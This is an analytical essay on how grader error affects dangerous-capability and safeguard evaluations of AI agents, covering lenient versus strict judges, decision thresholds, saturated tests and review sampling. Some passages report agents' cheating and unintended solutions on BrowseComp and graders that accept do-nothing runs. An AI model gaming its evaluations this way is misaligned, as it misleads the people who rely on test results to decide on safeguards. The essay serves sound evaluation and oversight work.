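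Developers rarely know a judge's error rates for a new model, since these can vary from one agent to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only where the labelled runs cover the agent being tested, and otherwise reporting a range. Its protocol has not yet been tried on real agent evaluations with live judges.

A developer can sometimes decide with only a range for the lenient grader's FPR. If the FPR is between 15% and 35%, a score of 54% means a true success rate between 30% and 47%, and that entire range is below the alarm threshold. If the FPR could be as low as 5%, the true rate could be as high as 53%, so the developer needs more evidence.

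### How likely a danger must be before acting

Let C_false be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_missed the cost of missing a real danger. If the probability of danger is *q*, acting costs (1 − *q*)·C_false on average and doing nothing costs *q*·C_missed. Acting is cheaper when

*q* > C_false/(C_false + C_missed)

If a missed danger costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds 10%.

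Medical researchers use the same rule. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* gives the example of a 10% threshold, at which a false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers how to make decisions in general when some errors are worse than others.

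The 10% is the probability that the model is dangerous, not its score on the test. A developer might reach that probability after a score of 30% on one test or 70% on another, depending on how hard the tasks are and what a real attack would require.

A strict grader can be the better choice even when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, because harmless models may greatly outnumber dangerous ones. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the harm from one false alarm counts as 1.

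| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 2 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Harmless models flagged | 285 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 14% | 61% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 | 303 | 199 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 30 | 345 | 619 |

The lenient test does less harm overall only if a missed danger is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a fifth of the models were dangerous and the tests had the same error rates, that ratio would fall to about three.

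### Ruling danger out

The argument for leniency is strongest when an alarm leads only to another test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how developers compare a new model with older ones to decide whether it needs closer testing. It says they may prefer to test too many models, because missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than running extra tests. C_false is small at this stage, so a lenient test can be worthwhile even if it raises many false alarms. A more accurate test can then inform the decision about safeguards.

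Leniency can also make a low score stronger evidence of safety. By the score formula, the true success rate can't exceed *S*/TPR. If a model scores 10% and the grader passes 98% of successful runs, the true rate is at most 10.2%, whatever the false pass rate. If the grader passes only 75% of successful runs, the true rate could be as high as 13.3%. If the TPR is unknown, a low score is weak evidence that the true rate is low.

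A strict grader, in turn, is better for showing that a danger exists. If its FPR is 2%, a score of 46% means that the model truly succeeds at least 45% of the time, whatever the TPR. With the lenient grader, a score of 54% shows only that the true rate is at least 39%.

However, a lenient grader can still fail good work. CVE-Bench's grading, for instance, passed some bad work and failed some good work. Leniency also can't correct for a model that refused the task or lacked a tool. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises caution about negative results because they may reflect an experiment's design rather than a limit on the model's ability.

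### Lost trust and early ceilings

One objection to lenient grading is that repeated false alarms make people less likely to act on later alarms. With the lenient test in the table, about six in seven flagged models are harmless. If officials came to ignore half of its alarms, they would act on about 24 of the 50 dangerous models, fewer than the 30 that the strict test flags.

A company that takes precautions on uncertain evidence can also fail to persuade others to act. Announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said that some models had clearly approached its capability thresholds, but that it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by other companies and governments. These results were ambiguous rather than proven false alarms, but results from a test known to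 be lenient would be hard to persuade others with too.

Another objection is that lenient scores reach their ceiling early and then don't show later gains in capability. The lenient grader in the first example sets off the alarm once the true success rate reaches 34%. A developer who looks only at the alarm can't tell a model that succeeds 34% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

Anthropic describes such a ceiling in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

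Other tests have had the same problem. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored in the range for Anthropic's second-tier threshold on harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by the time of its February 2026 risk report. The company therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, cites a task on which the model achieved a 427-fold speedup in one set-up, against a threshold of 100-fold.

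None of these sources attributes the ceiling to lenient grading, and tasks that are too easy would produce it even with a perfect grader. But the cases show that once a test stops distinguishing between models, a developer may have little to rely on beyond the opinions of its own staff.

*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels?* proposes keeping the highest danger thresholds and adding lower warning levels based on how far a model removes the obstacles that stop people from causing harm. This would help with both objections if a low-level alarm led only to further tests, because false alarms would matter less and developers could still see a model move from one level to the next.

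### Why safeguard tests reverse the direction

When a test measures a safeguard or good conduct, a pass means the model behaved safely, so a lenient grader makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer requires a safeguard to block 95% of attacks, and it actually blocks 94%. A grader that passes every safe response and a quarter of the unsafe ones would give it a score of 95.5%, so the safeguard would appear to meet the requirement.

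In tests of both dangerous capability and refusal, it is safer to record wrongly that a model did the harmful thing than to miss that it did. If a model first refuses a request but then explains most of a dangerous procedure, a cautious grader would pass the response in a capability test and fail it in a refusal test.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI models for robots recognise and respond to risk, reports its judge's error rates. It compared five candidate judges with the consensus of two experts who labelled 400 responses. GPT-5 agreed most closely with the experts, with false positive rates of 4.5% and 5.9% on the two parts of the test. False positives are the dangerous kind of error here because they mean the judge accepted inadequate responses.

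"False positive" can have the opposite meaning in another paper. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) treats risk as the positive class, so its false positives are needless warnings and its false negatives are missed risks. A 5% false positive rate is reassuring about hidden danger in the first paper but doesn't measure it in the second.

Trivial agents also need different treatment, because an agent that does nothing gets full marks on any test that only counts harmful actions. Such a test needs legitimate tasks as well. The R-Judge benchmark asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that 52.7% of R-Judge's 571 records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690, although its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance.

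### What each standard would catch, and at what cost

A do-nothing baseline is the easiest safeguard against bad grading, and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes it, but it finds only the crudest errors. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official graders for 146 τ²-bench tasks and found that 24 accepted a do-nothing run on the database comparison. Another 33 rejected that run but accepted one that was nearly correct but still wrong. The do-nothing baseline alone would have missed more than half of these 57 weak checks.

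Near misses can be easy to make. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, made them by cutting recordings of successful human runs just before the last required step. The case for requiring near misses in every dangerous-capability test is inferred from these results, not taken from a published standard. Near misses would show where a grader needs repair, but not whether agents' scores are inflated. For example, when *Scientific Agents* (2026) tightened a biology grader to reject hedged answers such as "label or other", no model's score changed.

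Measured error rates would catch subtler problems. Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment. Like balanced accuracy, alpha doesn't show which way a judge errs. If half the runs truly succeed, a judge that passes all of them can reach an alpha of 0.81 while also passing 19% of the failed runs. If evaluators had to publish how often each judge in a dangerous-capability test passes failed runs and fails successful ones, readers could see the direction of its errors, but this too is an inference.

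Expert labelling takes the most effort, and it has to be repeated when the agents change. *SALUS* (2026), which audits benchmarks of database queries, used 200 hand-labelled tasks for each version of a benchmark. It estimated that 39% of the tasks in one version were faulty, but even with that many labels, the 95% interval ran from 33% to 45%.

Using a cheaper grader could free up money for the labels. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that a language model with a single rubric sometimes graded as well as non-experts or better, at less than a thousandth of the cost. They still urge benchmark developers to check such graders against subject experts. If real successes are too rare to measure the true positive rate, experts could produce some, though a judge may treat human runs differently from an agent's.

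Human reviewers need random samples of both passes and failures to measure how often each is wrong, but targeted review finds more errors for the same effort. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), sending 8.3% of a judge's decisions for review caught 54% of the cases in which the judge had preferred the wrong answer. A random sample of the same size would catch 8.3% of them on average.

Checking only the runs on which two graders disagree could miss many successes. *Back to Basics* graded runs with a language-model judge and a set of checking programs. When a person reviewed 30 runs that both graders had marked as failures, three were successes. Both graders marked 2,256 runs as failures in total. At the same rate, about 226 of these would be successes, which is more than the 198 runs on which the graders disagreed. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but an evaluator trying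 to rule out a dangerous capability should also sample the runs that both graders marked as failures.

Such reviews are slow in specialised subjects. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the task writers explained why each run had failed, and other reviewers checked their explanations. They found that nine of the 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

Reviewing every run this closely would be impractical, so the most thorough checks should go to results near a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that when a model is far below a threshold, even a large measurement error wouldn't suggest that it was close. How near a result must be to get this review should depend on the grader. If evaluators know only that the TPR is at least 0.75 and the FPR at most 0.25, a model with a true success rate of 50% could score anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. Evaluators should therefore review every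 run behind a score in that range, though this is an inference from the score formula. Such a review would have caught both errors in the first example.

Once a grader has checked the parts of a task, reporting full completion and partial credit separately takes almost no extra work. A developer who looked only at completions would notice a danger late, because completions stay rare on long tasks until the agent gets nearly every step right. Average credit alone could make an agent that rarely finishes look dangerous. A developer could use partial credit to trigger more tests and full completion to decide on safeguards. This division is an inference, although the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

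Reporting the score with disputed runs counted as successes and again as failures adds only a line or two to a report. The choice made a very large difference to METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can also make hardly any. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 records that better detection of cheating found nine more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, and that marking them wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The recommendation to extend METR's practice of reporting both results to all dangerous-capability tests is an inference. If the two results fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the evaluator should rerun the affected tasks with the shortcut closed.

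Keeping the grader version fixed prevents a change of grader from being mistaken for a change in the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same graders for any comparison and labelling each version of an evaluation. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. A difference that large could move a model from 45% to above a 50% alarm threshold without any change in its ability. In *EmbodiSafety*, by contrast, changing the grader moved scores by at most 1.5 points. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, fixed its grader before grading began and repeated every result with a grader from another company.

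A fixed judge can go out of date. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a ceiling effect on the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, where the judge no longer distinguished between the outputs of current models. The paper recommends regular recalibration instead of a single check, and suggests that standards bodies could require calibrated judges and versioned protocols. One inference is that evaluators who replace a judge could run the old and new versions on the same transcripts, if they have kept them, and publish the difference, so that they can adjust the alarm before grading the next model.
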